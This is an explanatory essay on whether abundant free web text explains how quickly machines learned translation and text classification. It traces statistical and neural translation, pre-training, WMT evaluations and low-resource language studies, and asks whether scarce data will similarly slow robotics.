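# Did plentiful web text cause the rapid automation of language tasks, and can cheap data do the same for robotics and other data-poor fields?

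## What is the claim, and what would count as evidence for it?

Machine translation and text classification are two of the oldest tasks in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Classification means sorting texts into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail. Early systems relied on rules that people wrote by hand, or on examples that people labelled for one task at a time. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large collections of text, now do both tasks and many others. Most of that change took place within a few years.

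One explanation for the rapid automation of language tasks is that people had already posted the training text on the internet, where developers could collect it for free. If that is right, one might expect machines to take over work like folding laundry later than language tasks, because nobody has posted trillions of recordings of robot arms doing it.

### Barnett's claim

In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, a paper from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Barnett (2024) argues that language models' great progress on translation and classification "can largely be explained by" the huge quantity of text that anyone could collect from the internet for free, which let developers train models on an unprecedented scale. Because language is enormously complex, this progress is a counterexample to the natural assumption that the difficulty of training a model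 for a task depends mainly on the task's complexity.

Barnett is more tentative about fields with less data, such as general-purpose robotics, and speculates that difficulty there may depend heavily on how well a model carries over what it learned from a cheap, abundant source. Barnett calls the obstacle the transfer gap, a term in a fitted formula that remains however much cheap data the model has trained on. Recordings of the exact task are expensive, but a developer might avoid much of the expense by first training a larger model on something cheaper.

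Barnett offers the historical half of the claim as an opinion in the discussion at the end of the paper. The experiments measured how well one mid-sized language model adapted to five small datasets. None of the datasets came from robotics, and no experiment tested why translation improved when it did. Barnett also warns that firm conclusions about the difficulty of automating tasks would be premature. He first writes that text "largely" explains the progress, then in the next sentence makes the weaker claim that abundant data helps overcome the challenges of complex tasks, which hardly anyone would deny.

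### How raw text teaches a model

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. One token corresponds to about 0.8 English words on average, according to Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study of how much text exists. Take the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon on Sundays", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The sentence supplies six exercises:

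- given "The", predict "ferry";
- given "The ferry", predict "leaves";
- given "The ferry leaves", predict "at";
- and so on, up to "The ferry leaves at noon on", where the answer is "Sundays".

A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and the text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. To train a conventional classifier of hotel reviews, by contrast, a person has to read each review and mark it as praise or complaint. Training data for robots takes even more work to produce. According to the newsletter Construction Physics, a training example is typically a recording of a task, and someone has to make the recording.

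In each exercise, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss measures how bad the prediction was, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token. If that token is "noon", a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Training changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, a little at a time so that the average loss falls. Developers then measure the loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on.

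All this costs arithmetic, which the field calls compute. A standard rule of thumb, which Barnett also uses, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^23 operations. Text and compute multiply each other in this formula, so for a model of a given size, more text always means more compute. The history of language models therefore cannot easily separate the two, because both rose together.

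Pre-training means training a model to predict the next token on broad, cheap data. Its use for other tasks depends on transfer, which is improvement on one kind of data or task from training on another. To predict how an angry hotel review continues, a model needs to detect that the review is angry, which is most of what a review classifier has to do. Developers can then add fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset for the particular task. Brown and colleagues report that such a dataset usually has thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. They also showed that GPT-3 could often do a task with 10 to 100 examples placed in its input and no change to its parameters.

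### How much text there is

Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages. They used less than half of the filtered archive's 410 billion tokens, but went through small, high-quality sources such as Wikipedia about three times.

Training sets have since grown about a hundredfold. The Chinese company DeepSeek pre-trained the larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on 33 trillion tokens, 110 times GPT-3's figure. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion. Epoch AI, whose table of models goes back to 2010, finds that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. Growth from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4 was slower, at a little over twofold a year.

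As for the supply, Villalobos and colleagues estimated in June 2024 that the usable stock of public, human-written text is around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032. A longer version of the study, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they later revised, shows where such a number comes from:

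1. Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Multiplying the central values gives some 440 trillion tokens, and a simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each gives 510 trillion.
2. Much of this is junk. Between 10% and 40% of web text, after the removal of duplicates, is good enough for training.
3. A model can train on the same text more than once. The authors count this as enlarging the stock, by a factor of up to five.

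Middling values for the last two steps, a fifth and a factor of four, give about 400 trillion tokens, which is the same order of magnitude as the published estimate. Only about 100 trillion of these are distinct usable text, and the rest are repeats. The published figure of 300 trillion also includes repeats. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, but the gains from further passes shrank quickly.

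The estimate is somewhat uncertain. In 2022 the same group put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens. It raised the figure mainly because other researchers had found that well-filtered web pages can be better training data than curated collections, and that models can usefully train on the same text more than once. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* also found significant signs of AI authorship on 9% of English-language pages in a sample from June 2026, so not every new page adds to the stock of human-written text. Even so, robotics has no stock of public data on anything like this scale.

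### Three meanings of "explains"

"Text explains the automation of language tasks" could mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

**Text was necessary.** On this reading, machines would not have learned to translate and classify when they did without the large stock of free text, whatever hardware and methods were available. The direct test is to train the same model on less text, or skip pre-training, and see how much worse it gets. But the claim has to specify how much text was necessary. If four passes over the same text are nearly as good as one pass over four times as much fresh text, a developer could lose three quarters of a training set and suffer little, so an experiment that removes half the text and finds almost no harm doesn't show what removing 99% would do. Such experiments also can't show what would have happened in a world without web text, because researchers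 there would have spent those years on methods that need less of it.

Comparing languages comes closer to a natural experiment. English has vast amounts of digital text and many other languages have very little, while the models and chips are the same for all of them. If translation works much worse for languages with little text, that supports the claim that plentiful text is necessary. The comparison is imperfect because these languages also tend to attract less money and fewer researchers. A model might also translate a language with little text tolerably because it has learned from languages with more. In that case, plentiful text in that particular language was unnecessary, though plentiful text in some language may still have been essential.

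One version of the claim is that **text was sufficient**, meaning that once the text existed, automation would follow with any reasonable hardware and methods. To test this, one would hold the text fixed and vary everything else. Brown and colleagues came close to this when they trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size. In one test, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, putting worked examples in the input lowered the smallest model's performance by almost 20% and raised the largest model's accuracy by 10%. The same quantity of text produced very different abilities depending on how much compute was used with it, so text was not sufficient in this strong sense. Barnett does not claim that it was.

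**Text contributed most** is the natural reading of "largely", but it is also the hardest to make precise. The formula for compute multiplies text by model size, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit between two inputs that are multiplied. Gwern Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, does not divide it, and attributes the gains to making models, datasets and compute large together, with simple methods throughout.

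The question is easier to answer if we specify the comparison. The supply of text probably doesn't explain why machines learned to translate well in the late 2010s and not ten years earlier, because it seems to have changed too little. Villalobos and colleagues report that, by one method of estimation, Google's index stayed at roughly the same size for a decade, a result they find counterintuitive, and that the text on an average page grew by only 2% to 4% a year. Developers could, however, afford to process more text and knew how to use more of it, which points to compute and methods. Text is a much stronger candidate for explaining why language came before robotics. Researchers in both fields could buy the same chips and read the same papers, but only language had the text. The fields also differ in other ways, such as the consequences of a failed attempt and the ease of checking an answer.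 So text may explain the order in which fields were automated, but not the dates.

### From history to forecast

The forecast needs only the comparison between fields. Barnett does not set it out as a formal argument, but it has roughly this form:

1. Language tasks are complex, and machines learned to do them within a few years anyway.
2. Machines learned them earlier than other complex tasks mainly because text was plentiful and free.
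3. Data matters in the same way in other fields.
4. Robotics and some other fields have no comparable stock of data.
5. Nothing else will fill the gap quickly, whether transfer from cheap data or practice with automatic feedback.
6. Therefore machines will take over the work of those fields later than its complexity alone would suggest.

Few people dispute premise 1. Evidence on premise 2 can come from experiments that remove text, comparisons between languages, and estimates of how much compute and better methods contributed. Premise 3 is easy to overlook. Text might have been essential for language simply because language is a human convention, which a machine can learn only from what people say and write. A robot, by contrast, can in principle learn about gravity and friction, which are the same for everyone, by trying things. Comparisons between several fields test this premise better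 than any study of language alone. Premise 4 can be tested mostly by counting.

The conclusion depends most on premise 5, which Barnett leaves open. If a model trained on web text, images or video needs only a few hours of robot recordings to learn a new job, the shortage of robot data hardly matters, and the conclusion fails even if everything said about language is true. Conversely, if better chips and methods turned out to explain most of the progress in translation, the forecast would lose its precedent, but direct evidence could still show that a shortage of data slows progress in robotics.

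## How were translation and text classification automated?

Translation started with more available data than text classification. Parliaments, courts and news agencies publish translations every day, so developers could collect parallel text, the same content in two languages matched sentence by sentence, without paying for it. For classification, star ratings could serve as labels for customer reviews, but nobody had labeled the world's complaint letters with the department that should answer each one.

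Linguists built the first translation programs without examples, writing dictionaries and grammar rules by hand for each pair of languages. A few people still work this way. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the field's main yearly competition, and Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a programme for the 2026 conference, lists an entry made by "crossing dictionaries and translating rules".

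### Counting words

Around 1990 researchers at IBM replaced the rules with counts. To translate a French sentence f, their system looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of

P(e) × P(f | e)

A language model estimates the first factor, the probability of the English sentence, from English text alone. The researchers estimated the second, the probability of the French sentence given the English one, from parallel text, mainly the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. Suppose the French is "Le bac part à midi". "Bac" can mean a ferry or a tub, and parallel text will support both translations. The language model gives "the ferry leaves" a higher probability because it is much more common in English than "the tub leaves". From early on, translation therefore drew on far more plentiful single-language text as well as scarce parallel text.

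Researchers were slow to use the larger stock. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) pointed out that hundreds of billions of words were online, yet most people in the field still trained and compared their methods on a million words or fewer. They picked a small classification task, choosing the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "principal" and "principle". Nobody has to label examples by hand for this task, because the word used in an edited text is taken as the right answer. Banko and Brill trained several standard methods on up to a billion words, and all of them were still improving at that size. They suggested that the field might do better to spend its money on collecting text than on devising methods, though they acknowledged that most tasks don't come with ready-made labels.

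Google had the text and the machines to take this much further. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained language models for translation on up to 2 trillion tokens. These models were essentially tables of how often each short run of words occurs, and the largest table held 300 billion runs. To score "noon" after "ferry leaves at", the program divides the count of "ferry leaves at noon" by the count of "ferry leaves at". If the longer run never occurs, the program drops "ferry", repeats the calculation with the shorter run, and multiplies the result by 0.4. This method is called Stupid Backoff. Its scores don't add up to 1, as probabilities should, but it takes little computation, and as the amount of text grew, it came close to the quality of Kneser–Ney smoothing, the more careful standard method.

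Translations kept improving up to the largest model. The usual measure was BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. At first each doubling of the text added more than half a BLEU point, but by the end, when the new text was general web pages instead of news, a doubling added about 0.15. At that rate, another full point would have needed roughly a hundred times as much text.

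In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) generalised from Google's experience. They observed that speech recognition and translation had advanced further than document classification, despite being harder, because people routinely transcribe and translate, leaving behind large numbers of worked examples. Barnett gave a similar explanation fifteen years later. Halevy and his colleagues also argued that, because much of language consists of individually rare expressions, a simple model that stores millions of them does better than an elegant one that tries to reduce them to a few rules. They called memorisation "a good policy if you have a lot of training data".

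The lesson about data has held up better than the lesson about memorising. A year earlier, *Large and Diverse Language Models for Statistical Machine Translation* (Schwenk and Koehn, 2008) had already reported a gain of over 2 BLEU points from using a different kind of language model to re-rank a strong system's candidate translations. This model represented each word as a list of numbers, so what it learned about "ferry" could also apply to "boat". The comparison is rough because the two teams worked on different systems, but Google would have needed thousands of times more text to get the same gain from adding web pages alone.

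### Neural translation

Neural translation took over from about 2016 and did away with the tables of phrases. A neural network reads the source sentence, converts it into lists of numbers and writes the translation one token at a time. The approach needs far more arithmetic than counting does, and graphics processors had made that affordable. It also needs a lot of parallel text. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained both kinds of system from English into Spanish on growing amounts of it:

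| Words of parallel text | Statistical system (BLEU) | Neural system (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system was useless with the least text and overtook the older statistical system only at around 24 million words. Adding a big language model raised the statistical system's final score to 30.4, still below the neural system's.

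These scores are dated, and researchers later got much better results from small datasets by tuning neural systems for them. But the scores show why it is hard to divide the credit between method and data. On the full dataset, changing the method added 2.7 points, but that gain depended on somebody having collected the text. A researcher with half a million words would have been right to reject the new method.

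### From labels to raw text

Parallel text was no help to someone sorting complaints. A neural classifier started from random numbers and had to learn everything it would ever know about English from its labelled examples. In 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a way round this, which they called ULMFiT. It had three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next word on 103 million words of Wikipedia.
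2. Continue the same training on unlabelled texts of the kind to be sorted, such as film reviews.
3. Add a small classifier on top, and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples.

One test was to classify film reviews from the website IMDb as positive or negative. With 100 labelled reviews, a pre-trained model did as well as a model trained from scratch on about 1,000. When step 2 also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the same 100 labels were enough to match a model trained from scratch on about 10,000. Pre-training on Wikipedia therefore saved about 900 labels, and the unlabelled reviews, which were cheap and close to the task, saved about 9,000 more.

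Pre-training on cheap text substituted for labels, so its advantage shrank as labels became plentiful. With all the labelled reviews (over 20,000), pre-training lowered the error rate only from 5.6% to 5.0%. On a set of about 5,500 short questions to sort by topic, it nearly halved the error rate, from 10.7% to 5.7%.

Google researchers released BERT later the same year, applying the idea on a larger scale. The network was trained to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens in a passage from the words on both sides. The larger version had 340 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Fine-tuned separately for each task, it raised the best score on GLUE, a collection of mostly classification tasks, by 7.7 points to 80.5. Pre-training had to be done only once, and fine-tuning the resulting network into each new classifier took far less computation.

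GPT-3 could perform language tasks without being fine-tuned on them. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to the GLUE benchmark, it scored 71.8 with 32 labelled examples per task in its prompt. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system of the time scored 89.0.

It could also translate, although nobody had given it a set of parallel text to learn from. About 93% of the words in its training data were English. From Romanian into English it scored 39.5 BLEU, when the best system built for the purpose scored 39.9. From English into Romanian it managed 21.0 against 38.5. The same network did both, with the same method and the same compute, so neither can account for the gap between them. The obvious difference is that it had read far more English than Romanian. (Its way of splitting text into tokens had also been designed for English, which may explain some of the gap.)

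### Where the two tasks stand

Competitive translation systems now mostly start from a general language model. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry for 23 translation directions that consists largely of prompting. A language model writes a draft and then a series of revisions. Language models then compare the candidates in pairs, and the one with the most wins becomes the translation. The extra quality comes from using more compute during translation.

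*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human ratings of the strongest of 60 systems in 16 language pairs, using documents chosen to be difficult. In most pairs, raters marked each error and then gave a score from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, ranked first or tied for first among the machines in 14 pairs. Fifteen pairs also included a professional translation, which ranked first or tied for first overall in six. Gemini did at least as well as the professional in ten, including a tie for Korean. From English into Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 and the human translator 70.5, but into Icelandic Gemini scored 77.6 and the translator 87.5. No machine scored even 10 when translating into Maasai, a language with little digital text, but neither did the human translator, which casts some doubt on the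 ratings.

Such scores are imprecise for other reasons too. Raters who scored the same Chinese translations agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.23. Some of the Serbian raters marked correct passages as errors and failed to flag made-up words. A specialist therefore re-rated 40 Serbian documents from scratch, and still placed Gemini clearly ahead of the human translation.

The change seems to have come quickly. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reexamined earlier WMT competitions that used a detailed count of errors. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. Raters had also found errors in between 19% and 87% of the human segments, depending on the pair, so the machines were beating professional work of very uneven quality. Kocmi and colleagues note that translators for WMT don't revise their work as they would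 a sworn document or a published novel. The results also depend on the rating method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared methods on the same eight systems and found that WMT's own ratings left seven of the eight in one indistinguishable group, while a more detailed method separated them into seven groups. It also found that machines had passed the human translation on accuracy.

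By 2026 machines were producing much of the reference text used to judge translations. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations for its task on automatic scoring would be machine output that people had corrected or a program had selected. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten language pairs had no human reference of any kind and describes substitutes built from the output of seven models. Human raters scored the substitutes level with the strongest competitors when the selection program had kept a translation from a leading commercial model, and up to 17 points lower when it hadn't.

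People still improve machine translations when they correct them. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge gave corrected machine drafts an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry. Translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the ranking. The judge may simply score translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the original, as corrected drafts tend to.

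Classification is harder to score because the only standard for many categories is people's judgment, and people disagree. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi and two colleagues at the University of Zurich found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than paid crowd workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost. In 2025, Ljubiša Bojić and colleagues compared 33 people with eight versions of language models on 100 texts. Both groups were consistent about sentiment and political leaning. The models agreed with one another more than the people did about how strong an emotion was, and neither group was consistent about sarcasm.

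A model's labels can agree well with human labels on individual texts and still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. Also in 2025, Joachim Baumann and colleagues used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science. Even the best models' labels led to an incorrect conclusion for about one hypothesis in three, because small errors in the same direction can create a false effect or hide a real one. The models in both studies are older than today's, but a user who needs unbiased totals still has reason to check a sample by hand.

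### What happened to translators

A machine that matches a professional translator on a test document has automated only part of a job. In a 2025 study, the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States to measure the effect on employment. Each additional percentage-point rise in the use of Google Translate was associated with about 0.7 percentage points less growth in translators' employment. They estimate that the country would have gained some 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so the estimate mainly reflects statistical and early neural systems, which were much worse than current ones. The figure refers to jobs that were never created, so it doesn't imply that 28,000 people were dismissed.

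The translation industry has kept growing. According to Chinese industry figures in AFPBB News' *2026中国翻訳協会年次総会が武漢大学で開幕* (2026), the world translation market was worth $59.5 billion in 2025, 7% more than the year before. China had 1.135 million full-time translators that year, and 2,183 companies whose main business was AI translation. The same report describes people and machines working together as the industry's standard practice. These figures don't show what happened to translators' pay, because revenue can rise while each translator earns less per page.

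When people and machines translate together, a person often corrects the machine's draft. In *LocQE* (2026), annotators compared versions of English texts adapted for German users. They preferred the human editor's final version to the raw machine translation 61% of the time, preferred the machine's version 14% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining 25%. Automating translation has mostly meant that a machine writes the first draft, and whether a person edits it depends on how serious a mistake would be.

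### Causes that grew together

The timing of automation depended on more than the supply of text. Google counted 2 trillion tokens in 2007, while GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion in 2020 and could do far more. Counting takes a handful of operations per token, whereas GPT-3's training took about a trillion. The fastest supercomputer of late 2007 would have needed around 21 years to complete that training.

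From 2018 the three causes are much harder to tell apart. In about two years, the text used for pre-training grew more than two-thousandfold, from ULMFiT's 103 million words to GPT-3's 300 billion tokens. The number of parameters grew about five-hundredfold between BERT and GPT-3. Over the same period developers moved to the transformer, a 2017 network design that processes all the tokens of a passage at once during training and so makes good use of parallel chips. Each change made the others more valuable, because a larger network can learn from more text, and a method that learns from raw text is useful only to developers who have a lot of it and can pay for the computing.

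The history does support the narrower claim that text made a large difference even when the method and hardware stayed the same. When Howard and Ruder added cheap text but kept the network and labels the same, the model matched one trained without that text on 10 or 100 times as many labels. GPT-3 wrote much better English than Romanian, having been trained on far more English.

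## What happens to language tasks where text is scarce?

GPT-3's training data included no dedicated set of parallel text, but ordinary web pages contain translations. A hotel may describe its rooms in French and then in English, and a doctoral thesis may have an abstract in two languages. If models learn to translate from such pages, removing the pages from the training data should make them translate worse.

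### Translations in the training data

Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, looked for translations in the training data of PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters. PaLM had trained on 780 billion tokens. The search covered English paired with 44 other languages and had two stages:

1. The researchers cut the data into passages of at most 2,048 tokens and used a program to label the language of every token. A passage counted as bilingual if it had an unbroken stretch of English and another of a different language.
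2. Within each bilingual passage, a neural network turned every sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two sentences in different languages counted as a translation pair if their numbers were close enough.

About 1.4% of passages were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one translated sentence. These still yielded more than 30 million sentence pairs, with thousands for every language. The French–English pairs were nearly as good for training as standard data. A translation system trained from scratch on 3.3 million of them scored 37.3 BLEU, compared with 38.1 for one trained on the same number from a standard collection.

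To test whether the translations mattered, the researchers trained smaller models on samples of PaLM's data. They replaced the translations, about 0.5% of the sample, with other text so that every model trained on the same amount of text. The table shows average BLEU scores for translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
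|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

When trained without translations, the small model lost more than half its score and the larger one lost less than two points. With five worked examples in the prompt, the larger model lost three points. The larger "English only" model could still translate a little, but only from languages in the Latin alphabet. The filter had missed some foreign text, and the larger model may have learned more than the small one from that text and from similarities between languages. The experiment doesn't show how much a model of PaLM's full size depended on the translations.

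Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the test with more control over the data. They trained twelve models of 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). Removing the documents that mixed two languages, about 2% of the total, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Putting back only the translations, about 0.3% of the total, raised it to 20.2. Documents that switch between languages without translating were five times as common as the translations, but putting those back raised the score only to 12.4.

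Models trained without mixed documents often failed to translate at all. When asked to translate into German, they produced German only 44% of the time and otherwise mostly repeated the English. When they did write German, they lost detail, for example by turning a man's "kids" into his "family".

Scores on other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, hardly changed. Shao and colleagues conclude that text in separate languages is largely enough for understanding across languages. The evidence for this is weaker than for translation, because models this small are bad at some of the tasks anyway. On an English test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, where guessing gives about 50%, the models scored about 54% with or without the mixed documents.

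These results complicate Barnett's explanation. In small models, less than 1% of the text accounted for most of the models' ability to translate. But a developer who collects a lot of ordinary text in a language also gets a lot of translations. Briakou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between the number of single-language passages and the number with translations.

The model also has to keep training on translations. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), a model that received all its parallel text at the start of training learned to translate between English and Chinese, then lost the ability completely as training continued without parallel text.

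### From German to Fijian

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) compared how well 53 language models translate between English and 29 other languages. Each model translated the same English sentences into another language and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three other language models scored how much of the meaning had survived, and the scores were converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

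German accounts for about 6% of the pages in Common Crawl and scored 0.88, while Fijian accounts for about 0.0001% and scored 0.29. Across all 29 languages, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of a language's share was 0.86. Between German and Fijian, the score falls by about 0.12 on average for each tenfold drop in share. The correlation is still 0.84 without the Indo-European languages, so the pattern isn't just a difference between European languages and the rest.

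When a text is translated into another language and back, an error on the way out can cancel one on the way back. This is a weakness of the method, but it doesn't require a judge who knows Fijian. In a sample of 300 results, the judges' average scores correlated at 0.78 with those of three professional linguists.

Maltese doesn't fit the pattern. It makes up only 0.003% of Common Crawl but scored around 0.74. Burkert and colleagues point to its status as an official EU language, which brings institutional investment and carefully prepared parallel text. This fits the removal experiments, in which a small amount of translated text contributed far more to performance than its share of the data would suggest. Paid translation can apparently make up for a small web presence.

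The gap is also narrowing. From the earliest to the latest models in the test, the average score for the ten least-supported languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for the best-supported languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The best recent models reach about 0.74 on the least-supported group. Part of the difference in progress comes from the scale's ceiling, since well-supported languages such as German had little room to improve. It seems unlikely that the web gained much Fijian text in the same period, so developers must have found text elsewhere or made better use of what they had.

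Tasks other than translation show a similar pattern. In *M3Kang* (2026), a test of mathematics problems with pictures, accuracy across 12 languages closely followed each language's presence on the internet, especially in smaller models. The only exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was about as accurate in many of the languages as in English.

### How far other languages help

A model trained on little Swahili text may still learn something useful about Swahili from English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of transfer in 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Its web collection had 2.8 trillion tokens of English and 770 million of Swahili, a ratio of about 3,600 to 1.

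To find out whether Spanish helps with Portuguese, for example, they would first train a model on 42 billion tokens of Portuguese and record its loss. They would then train a second model on half Spanish and half Portuguese, and count the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. If Spanish made no difference, the second model would need 84 billion, because only half its text is Portuguese. The transfer score is

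(84 − tokens needed in billions) / 42

so a model that needed only 63 billion would score +0.5. A negative score means that the second language got in the way. The researchers ran this test on a subset of language pairs and estimated the rest from cheaper experiments.

English was among the five most helpful languages to train alongside for 19 of 30 languages. Closely related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese, or Indonesian and Malay, also helped each other. But the average score was negative, at −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. A model of limited size has to fit both languages into the same parameters, and the harm was smaller in larger models.

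The test understates the value of transfer for a language like Swahili because it compares equal amounts of training without accounting for the limited supply of Swahili text. Longpre and colleagues also compared training from scratch in one language with fine-tuning a model already trained on some 420 languages. Fine-tuning was better until the new training reached between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer would have to train on all the Swahili text nearly 200 times to reach the lower figure. However, the comparison unfairly favored the multilingual model because it didn't count that model's earlier training, which had included the same languages.

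Their fitted formula also predicts that a model trained on four times as many languages can keep the same loss in each with 32% less text per language, if it has 1.4 times as many parameters. That saving is useful but small next to a 3,600-fold shortage. The formula assumes equal amounts of text in every language, so it may underestimate how much trillions of tokens of English help a language with little text.

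*ShapleyLaw* (2026) also finds that the total help a language receives from the others in the training mixture closely predicts the model's loss on that language. The paper's additional tests covered English, French, German and Korean, none of which is short of text.

### Learning Kalamang from a book

Kalamang, which has fewer than 200 speakers in Indonesian New Guinea, has almost no text online. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether language models could learn to translate it from reference materials in their prompts. *Cartridges* (2025), which reuses the test, describes the materials as a grammar book, a list of words with English descriptions, and 375 sentences with English translations.

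Tanzer and colleagues scored the results with chrF, a 0-to-100 measure that resembles BLEU but compares short runs of characters. The best model scored 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. This looked like a way around the shortage of text, since a linguist can write a grammar of a language that nobody uses online.

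Seth Aycock and colleagues then asked which parts of the book had helped. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), they separated the book's example sentences, which come with English translations, from its explanations of grammar. Almost all the improvement came from the examples. They found similar results for Nepali and Guarani. An ordinary translation model fine-tuned on the Kalamang examples did about as well as a language model given the whole book. None of the researchers spoke Kalamang, so they could judge translations into it only by automatic scores.

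So the model still learned from parallel text, but it could learn from very little because it had already learned English, and a great deal about language in general, from a large amount of other text.

Even with more recent models, a grammar book isn't a dependable substitute for plentiful text. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 12.0 on Kalamang without any materials, on a variant of chrF that also counts words. With sections of the grammar book in the prompt, the best score was 27.8. But for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect of Switzerland, and Mandan, a Native American language, sections of a grammar book gave worse results than no book. *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (2026) describes an effort to teach models to use such materials better through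 trial and error, with each try scored.

### Rare numbers and rare facts

Text can also be scarce within English, because web pages mention some facts and numbers far more often than others. In 2022 Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and public training data, on simple arithmetic and counted how often each number in the problems appeared in that data. On some tasks, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. Multiplication follows the same procedure for rare numbers as for common ones, so the model had not fully learned it.

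In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues took a set of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each one. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. They also trained a smaller model after removing relevant documents, and its accuracy on the affected questions fell, so it is unlikely that the gap exists only because common facts are easier.

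The same thing happens with single words in translation. In *Just Go Parallel*, a model trained without deliberately added parallel text translated a word correctly more often if it had appeared in bilingual passages in its training data.

It's harder to know how far this holds for current models, because the leading developers don't publish their training data. In 2024, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested it indirectly on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. They asked the model to decode messages written in a cipher that shifts every letter along the alphabet. It got 92% right when the message was a likely string of words and 47% when it was an unlikely one. It did much better than earlier models on both kinds, but the likelihood of the text still affected its accuracy.

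Models have improved a lot since GPT-J, and they can now look up a rare fact or run a calculator. Frequency in the training text probably matters much less for arithmetic in practice than it did then. But a model can't work out an obscure painter's birthplace by reasoning if nobody wrote it down.

### Other reasons why small languages do worse

The comparison between languages has several confounders, the most serious of which is investment. Korean and Arabic have less text in Common Crawl than Czech or Indonesian, but Burkert and colleagues put them in their best-supported group because every major developer puts special effort into them. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compares models' scores in 30 languages with each language's economic weight, which tends to correlate with the amount of text. It still attributes much of the models' weakness in small languages to the uneven supply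 of web text.

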